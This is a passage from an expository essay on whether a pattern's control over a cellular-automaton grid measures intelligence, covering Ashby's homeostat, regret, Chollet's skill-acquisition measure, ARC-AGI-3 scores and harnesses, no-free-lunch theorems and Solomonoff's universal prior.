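Flint's corner would do badly in Schaeffer's automaton, even with empty surroundings, which would make the task much easier in Life. On an endless empty grid, every particle in a corner 10^20 cells wide would have left it after 10^20 steps, and the particles would then move apart forever without meeting again. Even an excellent computer in the corner would break up in this way.

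### Patterns that cannot be built or copied

Even in Life, there are stable patterns that no controller could make. In *What Can Oracles Teach Us About the Ultimate Fate of Life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) found a finite stable pattern containing a part whose only possible predecessor is itself. If that part is present at some step, it must have been present at every earlier step, so no collision of gliders can create it. Unlike the arrangements mentioned earlier that have no predecessor, this pattern can persist indefinitely if it is there from the start.

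Salo and Törmä found it using repeating patterns that fill the whole grid and have only one possible history. Such a pattern has low Kolmogorov complexity, so a target can be simple and still be impossible to reach exactly from any other starting point. Flint asks only for a state close to the target, so this result doesn't show that the smiley face is out of reach.

The other limit is that a world that can run every program may contain no machines that reproduce, even though a program can print its own text. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* with a one-dimensional automaton in which the heads of several Turing machines move along one shared tape. A head leaves an arrow in each cell to record which way it went, so all the arrows in its own territory point towards it. A head stops if it reaches a cell that another head has marked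 or comes close to another head.

In Cotler and colleagues' automaton, a single head can carry out any computation, given enough blank tape, but no head can pass information to another. For self-replication to count as non-trivial, they require at least that some finite pattern that changes over time can produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. They proved that their automaton cannot meet this condition, and that any automaton able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, region by region, must support self-replication. Life can simulate other automata in this way, so it supports self-replication.

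Aaronson described the general problem as a universe of "eggheaded nerds" who could search for counterexamples to a mathematical conjecture but couldn't build a shelter or find out whether they needed one.

### What influence measures

These cases count against using influence as a test of intelligence. Suppose someone runs the same program, with the same ability to reason and learn, in several worlds. In a Critters grid that starts in a random state, the program can't impose order on a much larger region. In Schaeffer's automaton, the machine running the program disperses unless its surroundings hold it together. In the automaton of Cotler and colleagues, the program may work perfectly until it reaches another head's mark. The program is equally intelligent in all of these worlds, but its influence depends on their laws and on its surroundings.

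Influence could still be useful for comparing patterns in the same world. If one pattern controls a region and another fails to do so from the same starting conditions, the difference must come from the patterns. But the first pattern may have succeeded because it has a sturdier body or a better supply of fuel, not because it is more intelligent.

Flint could reply that he was interested in a narrower claim. When a reader proposed a smoother automaton than Life, Flint answered that the real question was what is possible "within our physics". He had also accepted that, unlike in our universe, a pattern in Life doesn't have to collect resources. Perhaps, then, the AI hypothesis fails in Life but holds in our universe, where any controller has to find order to use up.

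The need for fuel makes control harder but doesn't by itself require learning. If the designer knows what the fuel looks like and how to use it, a fixed-rule controller can search for it and respond the same way each time. Unforeseen kinds of fuel would raise the same problem as unforeseen objects in ash.

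## What separates learning a rule from following one?

A controller that encountered a fuel its designer had not foreseen would have to change how it responds. But some program would have to govern that change, and the designer could fix that program in advance too. In this sense a learning algorithm is as fixed as the switch in a thermostat. Its policy is still a function, and that function doesn't change as it learns. If a learner started from the same state twice and received the same observations, it would act the same way both times unless it made random choices.

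So the difference must be in how the fixed rule uses the past. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes a learning system as two functions and a state. One function updates the state after each step, based on what happened. The other turns the current state into a program for the task. A simple thermostat has no such state, so it always responds to 17 degrees in the same way. A learner can respond differently to the same reading in January and in March because its state has changed, even though its two functions have not.

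A system can change state without learning. A bedside lamp turns on at one press of its button and off at the next, so its response depends on earlier presses, but no series of presses makes the lamp better at anything. The definition of learning used here therefore also requires better results in worlds that the system could not tell apart at the start.

### From a fixed sequence to an open class of worlds

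Systems can be arranged on a ladder by how much use they make of what they observe:

- *Fixed sequence.* The system does the same things in the same order whatever happens. A glider gun fires on schedule even if its gliders are building a crystal that will destroy it.
- *Response to the present input.* A thermostat does this, and so does the replicator that tests building sites with sparks.
- *Identification.* The designer lists several possible worlds and supplies a response for each, and the system works out which world it is in. An example is a controller that checks whether an off cell with six on neighbours turns on, then runs one of two prepared programs.
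- *Learning in an open class.* The designer cannot list the worlds, so the system has to construct a response as well as choose one.

Identification gradually becomes open learning as the family of possible rules grows. Suppose a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. That gives 18 cases (two states times nine counts), and each can leave the cell on or off, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules, including Life's. A controller could identify the rule by observing all 18 cases. But no designer could write a good program by hand for every rule, so the controller would have to work out for itself how to use the one it found. If a cell's next state might depend on cells at any distance, the list of possible rules is itself infinite.

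No system can learn equally well in every conceivable world. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem is weighted equally. A learner therefore needs some assumptions about its world. An open class is too wide to list, but it still has limits.

### Ashby's homeostat

A machine with very simple parts can learn a little. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built one in 1948 and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). His homeostat had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing like a needle. Each needle's position controlled a current to the other units, and these currents pushed their needles. If the connections were suitable, a needle that Ashby displaced would return to the centre; otherwise, the needles would swing to the ends of their range.

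A second feedback loop changed the first. When a needle moved outside its limits, a relay moved a stepping switch to its next position, which changed the strength and direction of that unit's connections. Each switch had 25 positions, with values taken from a table of random numbers, so the four units had 25^4 = 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping until the needles stayed within their limits.

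Ashby could also reverse a connection by hand, so that a push that had steadied a needle now drove it away. The switches would then step again until they reached another combination that worked. A thermostat has no way to correct itself like this, so if somebody swapped its wires, it would keep turning the heating off when the room was cold.

The homeostat therefore learns, by the definition used here. Its response to a given needle position changes because of earlier failures, and the change restores stability in a world that it could not distinguish from the old one beforehand. But it learns little, because a failure only makes it try another setting, and it keeps no record of settings that used to work. Its learning is also closer to identification than to open learning, because the designer supplied every setting it tries.

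### Regret in a game of ten steps

*Regret* is a standard measure of how much reward a system loses through ignorance of its world. It is the total reward the best policy for that world would have earned, minus the total the actual policy earned.

In a ten-step game, a player chooses action 0 or action 1 at each step. In world A, action 0 always earns a reward of 1 and action 1 earns nothing. In world B, the rewards are reversed. The two worlds are equally likely, and the player sees each reward before choosing again.

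| Policy | Earns in A | Earns in B | Average earnings | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Start with 0, switch after a loss | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Any other sequence fixed in advance also earns 5 on average, because each action earns a reward in exactly one of the two worlds. No policy can average more than 9.5, because the player must choose the first action before seeing anything. In a game of 1,000 steps, the average regret of "always 0" would rise to 500, while the switching player's would still be 0.5.

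The value of learning depends on how uncertain the player was. If world A has probability p, "always 0" earns 10p on average and the switching player earns 9 + p, a difference of 9(1 − p). The difference is 4.5 at even odds and 0.09 at 99%, and learning adds nothing if the player knows that the world is A. This is a small example of Kosoy's objection to Flint. It also shows that low regret in a single world is no evidence of learning, since "always 0" has no regret in world A.

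The designer of the switching player knows that the odds are exactly even, but not which action will pay. Learning still nearly doubles the average, because the first payoff shows which action will pay at each later step. If a fresh coin toss decided this at every step, every policy would average 5.

Whether "switch after a loss" is a fixed response to the present input depends on what counts as input. If the input is only the latest payoff, the response depends on experience, because a payoff of 1 leads to action 0 in world A and to action 1 in world B. If the input also includes the player's own last action, the rule never changes, and the player always repeats that action after a win and switches after a loss. A lever that stays where the player left it could even store that action. It makes sense to judge the whole system, including whatever holds the record, and the player and lever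 together do learn.

Remembering only the last step is not enough when payoffs are unreliable. Suppose the better action pays 90% of the time and the other pays 10% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, a player who knew which action was better would expect to earn 900. The switching player would earn about 820, because it abandons the better action whenever that action fails to pay. A player that kept a running count of the evidence for each action being the better one, and always chose the action the count favored, would earn only about 0.6 less in total than the player who knew, however long the game lasted. The homeostat behaves more like the switching player.

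Learners also need to survive their mistakes. If a wrong first action in the ten-step game stopped all later payoffs, no policy could average more than 5. In Life, ash poses a similar risk to any machine that sends out probes.

### Chollet's measure

A player whose designer told it the answer has less regret than any player that has to learn it, so low regret alone doesn't show that a player has learned. Chollet argues that every test of skill has this weakness, because developers can "buy" skill without making a system any more intelligent.

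A system can get its skill from prior knowledge or from training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. This is close to itaibn0's distinction between inner and outer intelligence. Chollet points out that with enough training examples, even a table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

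Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces a similar but older definition from psychology, "the capacity to acquire capacity", to H. Woodrow.

In Chollet's formal version, a system goes through training on a task and then produces a program that has to handle new situations without further help. The system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the chosen scope, of

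ω × θ × Σ [ p(C) × G / (P + E) ].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system succeeds, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. S is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and H(S) is its length in bits. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input.

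- P, for *priors*, is [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S). It is the share of the solution that the system had from the start.
- E, for *experience*, adds up how much relevant information each training step offers that the system does not yet have, and divides the total by H(S). A slow learner that needs to see the same thing again gets charged for it again.
- G, for *generalization difficulty*, is H(S | R, initial system) / H(S), where R is the shortest program that would have done best in training. It is the share of the solution still missing after one combines R with the system's built-in knowledge.

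Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, and a system starts with 200 of them and gets the other 800 from training. Then P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. If R and the initial system together leave 400 bits unexplained, G is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4. A slower learner that needed the same 800 bits twice would have an E of 1.6 and a ratio of about 0.22. A system with 900 bits built in could not score above about 0.1, because at most 100 bits would be left for it to generalize.

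A controller with the whole solution built in has a P of 1 and a G of 0, so it scores zero. Gurkenglas's design would score zero on Flint's task even if it drew the face perfectly, provided its built-in responses were all it needed.

But every player in the two-world game also scores zero, including the one that switches. In world B, the shortest program that does best in training is "always 1", and the player needs nothing more afterwards, so there is nothing left to generalize. Chollet's standard is therefore stricter than both the definition of learning used here and Kosoy's criterion, which a system can meet by identifying the rules of its world.

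### Objections to the measure

The term for generalization difficulty seems to conflict with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of past data is usually the best guide to new cases. Chollet replies that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which the simplest account of the past leaves out. In his example, the point at −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true", so a very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero". The next point, at −0.1, is "true". The short rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example proves that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the new point had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

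Another objection is that the evaluator chooses the scope of tasks and their values, so the measure is not absolute. Chollet accepts this and rejects attempts, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, to put all intelligence on one universal scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, and human thinking is similarly general only across the kinds of problem that people face. He therefore wants AI tests to use human tasks and to assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

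Chollet's definition may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would help researchers build more flexible systems, and he did not claim it was the only correct one. That aim is reasonable, but a fixed-rule controller scores zero on his measure because he chose to measure learning, which weakens any argument from the measure that such a controller cannot be intelligent.

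The most practical worry is about testing. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given object. Chollet instead offered a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet himself had asked for evidence that any benchmark's scores are statistically linked to success at real-world tasks.

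### ARC-AGI-3

In the original ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The latest version tests something closer to what Kosoy asked for, because the player has to discover how a small world works by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

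ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules that the player could have discovered earlier. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and goals.

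The designers also tried to rule out success without learning. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they made exceptions for easy opening levels. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical use of Kolmogorov complexity.

A player's score depends on how many actions they take the first time they play a level. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If the AI needs 100, it gets 1%. Actions spent exploring count too, so the score reflects how much experience the player needed. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, so an AI can compute for as long as it likes.

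For the human comparison, the Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished it, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, the Foundation had changed it to a player near the middle of those who completed the level, such as the third-best of five.

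The best AI score at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to the Foundation's April figures. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the latest results, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

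### Why one model has two scores

The two set-ups differ in what Astra could carry over from one move to the next. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read, and OpenAI's software condensed long histories to fit. The best scores in the two harnesses came from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness.

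OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard test put its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a new score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that general settings open to all of a company's customers were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not.

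The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes results from two harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The gap is still informative about what learning requires. Playing a game does not alter the model's built-in parameters, so the rule stays fixed and only the state changes, as in Chollet's description of a learner. The same model did far better when more of that state survived from move to move.

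In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. By the benchmark's measure, Astra now needs less experience than people do to learn an unfamiliar game. But the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the test set, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt.

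### Learning new rules or recognizing old ones?

Systems low on the ladder can still score high if their designers know the games. To make this point, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying a fixed sequence of actions recorded from people. The Foundation therefore bases official scores on games it keeps private.

Strategies that people build into a system can fail in the same way. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

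Even if a game is private, a model that has practised on thousands of similar games might recognize a familiar set of rules rather than learn a new one. The Decoder reports some evidence of this from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games, though the test could not establish what Anthropic had used for training.

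These results come from one small private test of Opus 5, not Astra. Astra's notes suggest that it does work out rules during play. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others for combat and patrolling guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

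ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra a general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite way to win. A system that can learn all of them might still struggle in a world where the same action doesn't always have the same effect, or where it can't try again after a mistake.

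## What does the prior over initial conditions change?

Learning helps in the ARC-AGI-3 games because each game keeps its rules from one level to the next, so players can use what they have seen to predict what comes later. In Flint's control question, by contrast, a controller can't infer anything about the initial states of cells further out from the cells it has already seen, because the prior over initial conditions is uniform. Kosoy suggested a different prior for this reason.

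### A prior that rules out learning

In the two-by-two patch described earlier, each cell is on with probability 1/2 regardless of the other three. The same holds for a patch of any size, because the next cell is on in exactly half of the arrangements that fit what a controller has seen.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap ran into this problem while looking for a way to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he considered giving equal weight to every complete description of a small world, which seems fair before anyone has observed anything. In his example, each of 101 things either has some property or lacks it. After someone observes 100 of them, this measure still gives the last one a probability of 1/2 of having the property, no matter how many of the others have it. Carnap rejected the measure because adopting it would mean deciding "never to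 let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

He preferred to give equal weight to each possible total. In the two-by-two patch, the number of on cells ranges from zero to four, so each total gets 1/5. Only one arrangement has four cells on, so it gets the full 1/5. Four arrangements have three on, so each gets 1/20. If three cells are known to be on, the fourth is on with probability (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20), which is 4/5. In the larger example, 100 observations of the property raise the probability that the last thing has it to 101/102.

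Both measures start from a kind of equal treatment and contain no information about the actual world, but learning from experience is possible under only one of them.

### No free lunch

The same result appears in machine learning as the "no free lunch" theorems, which Chollet cited to show that every learner needs some assumptions. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with three bowls of oatmeal. Each morning, somebody predicts whether that day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier ones turned out. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method picks one of two answers in each of seven situations (nothing seen yet, two possible first days, and four possible pairs of days), so there are 2^7 = 128 methods.

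Each of the 128 methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average. Expecting tomorrow to be like today works no better than expecting the opposite or predicting "tasty" every morning.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree because they think the uniform distribution over histories is an unmotivated assumption that amounts to assuming learning is impossible. That is a good reply about the real world, where nobody has told us that all histories are equally likely. But it doesn't help a controller in Flint's grid, where the uniform prior is part of the question.

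A non-uniform prior does not by itself make a given learner successful. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert compared cross-validation, which tries several methods on data kept back from training and picks the best, with a perverse procedure that picks the worst. Loosely speaking, he found that when learners are tested on cases they have not seen, as many possible worlds suit the perverse procedure as suit cross-validation. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he emphasized that this applies to priors as well as to single worlds. For example, if tasty and bad mornings usually alternate, someone who expects a change will do better than someone who expects more of the same.

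A learner needs a source for assumptions that fit its world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a set of candidate hypotheses as an input separate from the data. We can then evaluate a method relative to that set without claiming that it would do well everywhere. For a controller in Life, the designer supplies the set.

### Why ash has regular statistics

Under a uniform prior, averages over large areas are very predictable even though individual cells are not. A cell's state after t steps depends only on the initial states of the cells within t rows and t columns of it. After 1,000 steps, its state depends on a square 2,001 cells wide, and two cells whose squares do not overlap are independent. Flint's grid has room for more than 10^53 such squares side by side. Since the same rules apply in all of them, the share in which a block forms at the centre will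 almost exactly equal the probability that one forms there.

The designer can work out such probabilities before the run starts. The 27% density after one step came from counting the arrangements of a cell's neighbours. The second step involves 25 cells and about 34 million arrangements, which a computer can check quickly. The tenth involves 441 cells, which have far too many arrangements to check, so the designer would run random grids and count the results, as Flammenkamp did for his census of ash.

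After this, the controller has no statistics left to learn. It must still sense whether a block or a beehive lies ahead, but nothing it has encountered so far improves its predictions about a distant region.

Donald Hobson went further in the discussion under Flint's post. He argued that if the surroundings were chaotic and changed faster than a controller could think, the controller could usefully reason only about Life in general. The designer could have done that reasoning in advance and built in the conclusions.

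The weak point in this argument is that the designer can do only a limited amount of computing. An object that appears once in every 10^20 cells would almost certainly have escaped Flammenkamp's census, but Flint's grid would contain about 10^40 copies of it. A controller that met this object repeatedly might learn by trial and error to remove it, and so do better than a controller with only the designer's list of responses. But it would have discovered a consequence of rules that the designer already knew, rather than anything particular to its own grid. Kosoy's claim that the laws and the distribution are "known" is correct in this sense, although a real designer might not know everything that follows from them.

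### The universal prior

Kosoy's alternative was to fill the grid from something like the universal prior. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explains it as the result of feeding random programs to a computer. Toss a fair coin for each bit of a program, run the program on a universal machine, and look at the sequence of bits it prints. The prior probability that a sequence begins with the string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

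M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the sum never counts the same coin tosses twice. To apply the formula to a Life grid, one can read the cells in a fixed order, such as row by row, and write 1 for on and 0 for off.

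Legg illustrates the universal prior with programs written in C. A program that prints 1s forever fits on one short line, and a program that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. The prior therefore assigns a much higher probability to an endless row of 1s than to the digits of π, though it rules out neither.

A prior with only three hypotheses shows how this leads to learning. Suppose a row of cells is random with probability 1/2, alternates as 0101… with probability 1/4, and alternates as 1010… with probability 1/4. The controller reads the first four cells as 0101. Random cells would produce this string one time in 16, so the random hypothesis now has a weight of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The first alternating sequence was certain to produce it, so its weight stays at 1/4, or 8/32. The string rules out the second. The weights now total 9/32, so the probability that the row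 alternates as 0101… is 8/9. The next bit is certain to be 0 if the row alternates and has a 1/2 chance of being 0 if it is random, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

| Bits read | Probability that the row alternates | Probability that the next bit fits the alternation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

If the fifth bit were 1, the row would have to be random, and the controller would predict 1/2 from then on.

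The uniform prior gives 1/2 at every stage. So does Carnap's preferred measure after 0101, because it counts how many cells are on and ignores where they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he did not intend this equal treatment for cases where a thing's name records its position in a mathematical structure, as a cell's coordinates do. Even when every cell in a row is on, his measure gives "all N cells are on" a probability of only 1/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer. Under the universal prior, that probability never falls below a fixed positive value, because the program that prints 1s forever is the same length however long it runs.

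### Solomonoff's bound

A second version of the universal prior, always within a constant factor of M, makes it easiest to see how quickly the prior leads to good predictions. It is a weighted mixture of every computable probability distribution and some defective ones, whose probabilities add up to less than one. Each distribution μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity.

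Suppose that μ is the distribution that really produces the bits. At each step, compare the probability that the mixture gives to the next bit being 0 with the probability that μ gives. In 1978, Solomonoff proved that the expected squares of these differences, added up over an infinite sequence, satisfy

total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).

If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 34.7. A prediction off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500, however long the sequence continues.

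The proof depends on μ being one of the distributions in the mixture. This means the mixture gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Legg shows that the total squared error is at most half the expected natural logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's. That ratio never exceeds 2^(K(μ)), so the total squared error is at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

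The same rule holds in the three-hypothesis example. If the row is 0101…, the true hypothesis started with a weight of 1/4, or 2^(−2), so the bound is 0.35 × 2, or about 0.69. The actual errors are 1/2 for the first bit, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. Their squares add up to about 0.35.

The probability distribution for fair coin tosses also has a very short description, so a predictor that uses the universal prior soon gives probabilities close to 1/2 when the cells are random.

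No machine in Life could use this prior exactly, because no program can compute it. A program can only approximate it from below, by running more and more programs and adding their contributions as their output appears. Any computable predictor also fails on some sequence that follows a rule. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, outputting the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor is wrong every time. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type against Carnap's measures in 1963.

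Solomonoff's bound also applies only to an observer whose predictions don't affect the sequence. Legg gives the example of someone predicting the movements of the planets. A controller in Life changes what it will see next, and one bad collision may destroy it before it has seen enough to predict well.

### Filling the grid from the universal prior

Kosoy didn't work out how her suggestion would affect Flint's question. The steps below are an inference from the definitions, not a result published by her or Solomonoff.

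In Kennaway's counterexample, the grid is empty except for the controller and a rotated copy of it. These surroundings fix the state of all 10^60 − 10^40 cells outside the designer's corner, so the uniform prior gives them a probability of 2^(−(10^60 − 10^40)). But a program can produce the same surroundings by generating the controller, rotating it and leaving every other cell off. If the controller's Kolmogorov complexity is K and the extra instructions take c bits, the universal prior gives these surroundings a probability of at least about 2^(−(K + c)).

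That is an enormous increase, because K can't be much more than 10^40 and would probably be far smaller for anything that people designed. It is still too small to matter. If K + c were a million bits, it would contribute about 1 in 10^301,030 to the probability, which would barely affect a success rate of 99%. The same estimate applies to any surroundings defined as "whatever defeats this particular controller", if a short program could work out what those were. A controller with a low K is more likely to encounter such surroundings than a complicated one, because they are simpler to specify.

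Surroundings with very short programs, such as an empty grid, a grid of stripes, or a grid that repeats one small block, matter much more. Their probabilities depend on the universal machine. If the program for an empty grid took six bits, that grid would have a probability of at least 1/64, or about 1.6%. Gwern's face-drawing machine assumed empty surroundings, so if it worked there, it would then meet Flint's lower threshold of 1% without sensing or learning anything. Under the uniform prior, it would almost certainly hit ash and fail, so a prior with more patterns can make the task easier.

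The higher threshold of 99% is more demanding, partly because random grids still occur. One short program copies the rest of its input to the output, which produces a random grid when the input comes from coin tosses. If the instruction to copy takes five bits, random grids have a combined probability of at least 1/32, or about 3%. A controller that has to succeed 99% of the time must therefore still be able to clear ash. It must also deal with orderly surroundings that a cleaner designed for ash might never have encountered, such as a grid filled with copies of an object that sends gliders back at the controller.

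### Would this force a controller to learn?

When a designer doesn't know which pattern fills the grid, a long enough list of possible grids could replace much of the system's ability to find out. If a prior gives different grids the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven together have a probability of 99.2%. Whenever the possible grids can be numbered one after another, then for any threshold below 100%, some finite list of them has at least that total probability. The designer could work out a response to each grid on the list, where one exists, and store the responses in a fixed table.

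Flint's grid has a finite number of cells, so a finite list of all its possible states exists, but the list is too large to store in the corner. Under the uniform prior, a list that reached 99% would need to include 99% of the 2^(10^60 − 10^40) possible surroundings, and the corner has only 10^40 cells.

Under the universal prior, a table of responses to the simple grids would fit in the corner. There are at most 2^L valid programs of L bits or fewer, because no valid program may be the beginning of another. If each response took a million cells to store, the corner would have room for 10^34 responses, enough for every program of up to 112 bits. Random grids would still be a problem, because if they had 3% of the probability, a table that covered 99% would have to include about two-thirds of them. A table could therefore work only alongside a general method for clearing ash. Since nobody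 can compute the prior exactly, the designer would also have no reliable way to find out how much probability belongs to grids that are neither simple enough for the table nor random enough to produce ordinary ash.

Even where a table would fit, the controller may not need to identify its grid. Levine's Turing machine overwrites each symbol in turn, so it succeeds whatever pattern the tape contains. If different objects need different treatment, a controller can look at each one and respond, which requires sensing but not learning. The controller needs to learn when the same current input requires different responses in different grids and it can tell from earlier observations which response is right.

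For example, suppose the controller keeps detecting what look like single blocks. In one grid, each block stands alone and a glider can safely remove it. In another, each block is the near edge of a larger structure that extends beyond the sensors' range and explodes when a glider hits it. A rule that responds only to the block must treat both grids alike, but a controller that records what happened at the first few blocks can use the right method for the rest.

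If this controller had both grids in its table, it would find out which regularity its surroundings had and act differently as a result. Its designer knew about each regularity but not which one was present. This seems to be enough for Kosoy's phrase "detect patterns in the initial conditions", and it is also learning by the definition used here, on the rung of the ladder called identification. But the controller has not found any regularity that its designer missed, and a table of any size will not satisfy someone who thinks intelligence must include the ability to do so.

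The distinction becomes less clear as the table grows. Nobody could write 10^34 responses by hand, so a practical designer would write a short program that generates candidate grids, discards those that don't match what the controller has observed, and plans a response to the ones that remain. The controller would then be searching through regularities that no person had examined, which is closer to learning in an open class. This would also be a crude version of Solomonoff's method. So the universal prior doesn't logically require a controller to learn in the open-ended sense, but under it a learner is much smaller than a table that covers the same grids.

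### When the laws are unknown too

Kosoy's other condition was that the system might have to learn the automaton's rules. This can give a controller something to learn even if the initial conditions are uniformly random.

Each of the 262,144 rules described earlier is a list of 18 cases with an answer for each. A controller that could watch a random patch of 10,000 cells for a single step would see even the rarest cases, such as an on cell whose eight neighbours are all on, about 20 times each on average. It could then work out the whole rule, which also governs distant cells, though it would learn nothing about how those cells began.

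This works because the rule is the same everywhere and at every step, which the designer has to assume. If every cell followed its own randomly chosen rule, watching one cell would not help predict another.

A uniform prior over the 262,144 rules also prevents a controller from using some cases to learn about others. The 18 answers are independent, so seeing 17 of them gives no information about the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with the same structure, in which a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, making eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four possibilities for the other two. If these are equally likely, every method of prediction is wrong about the untasted kinds half the time on average. A prior that gave more weight to rules with short descriptions would let a controller make an informed guess about an unseen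 case.

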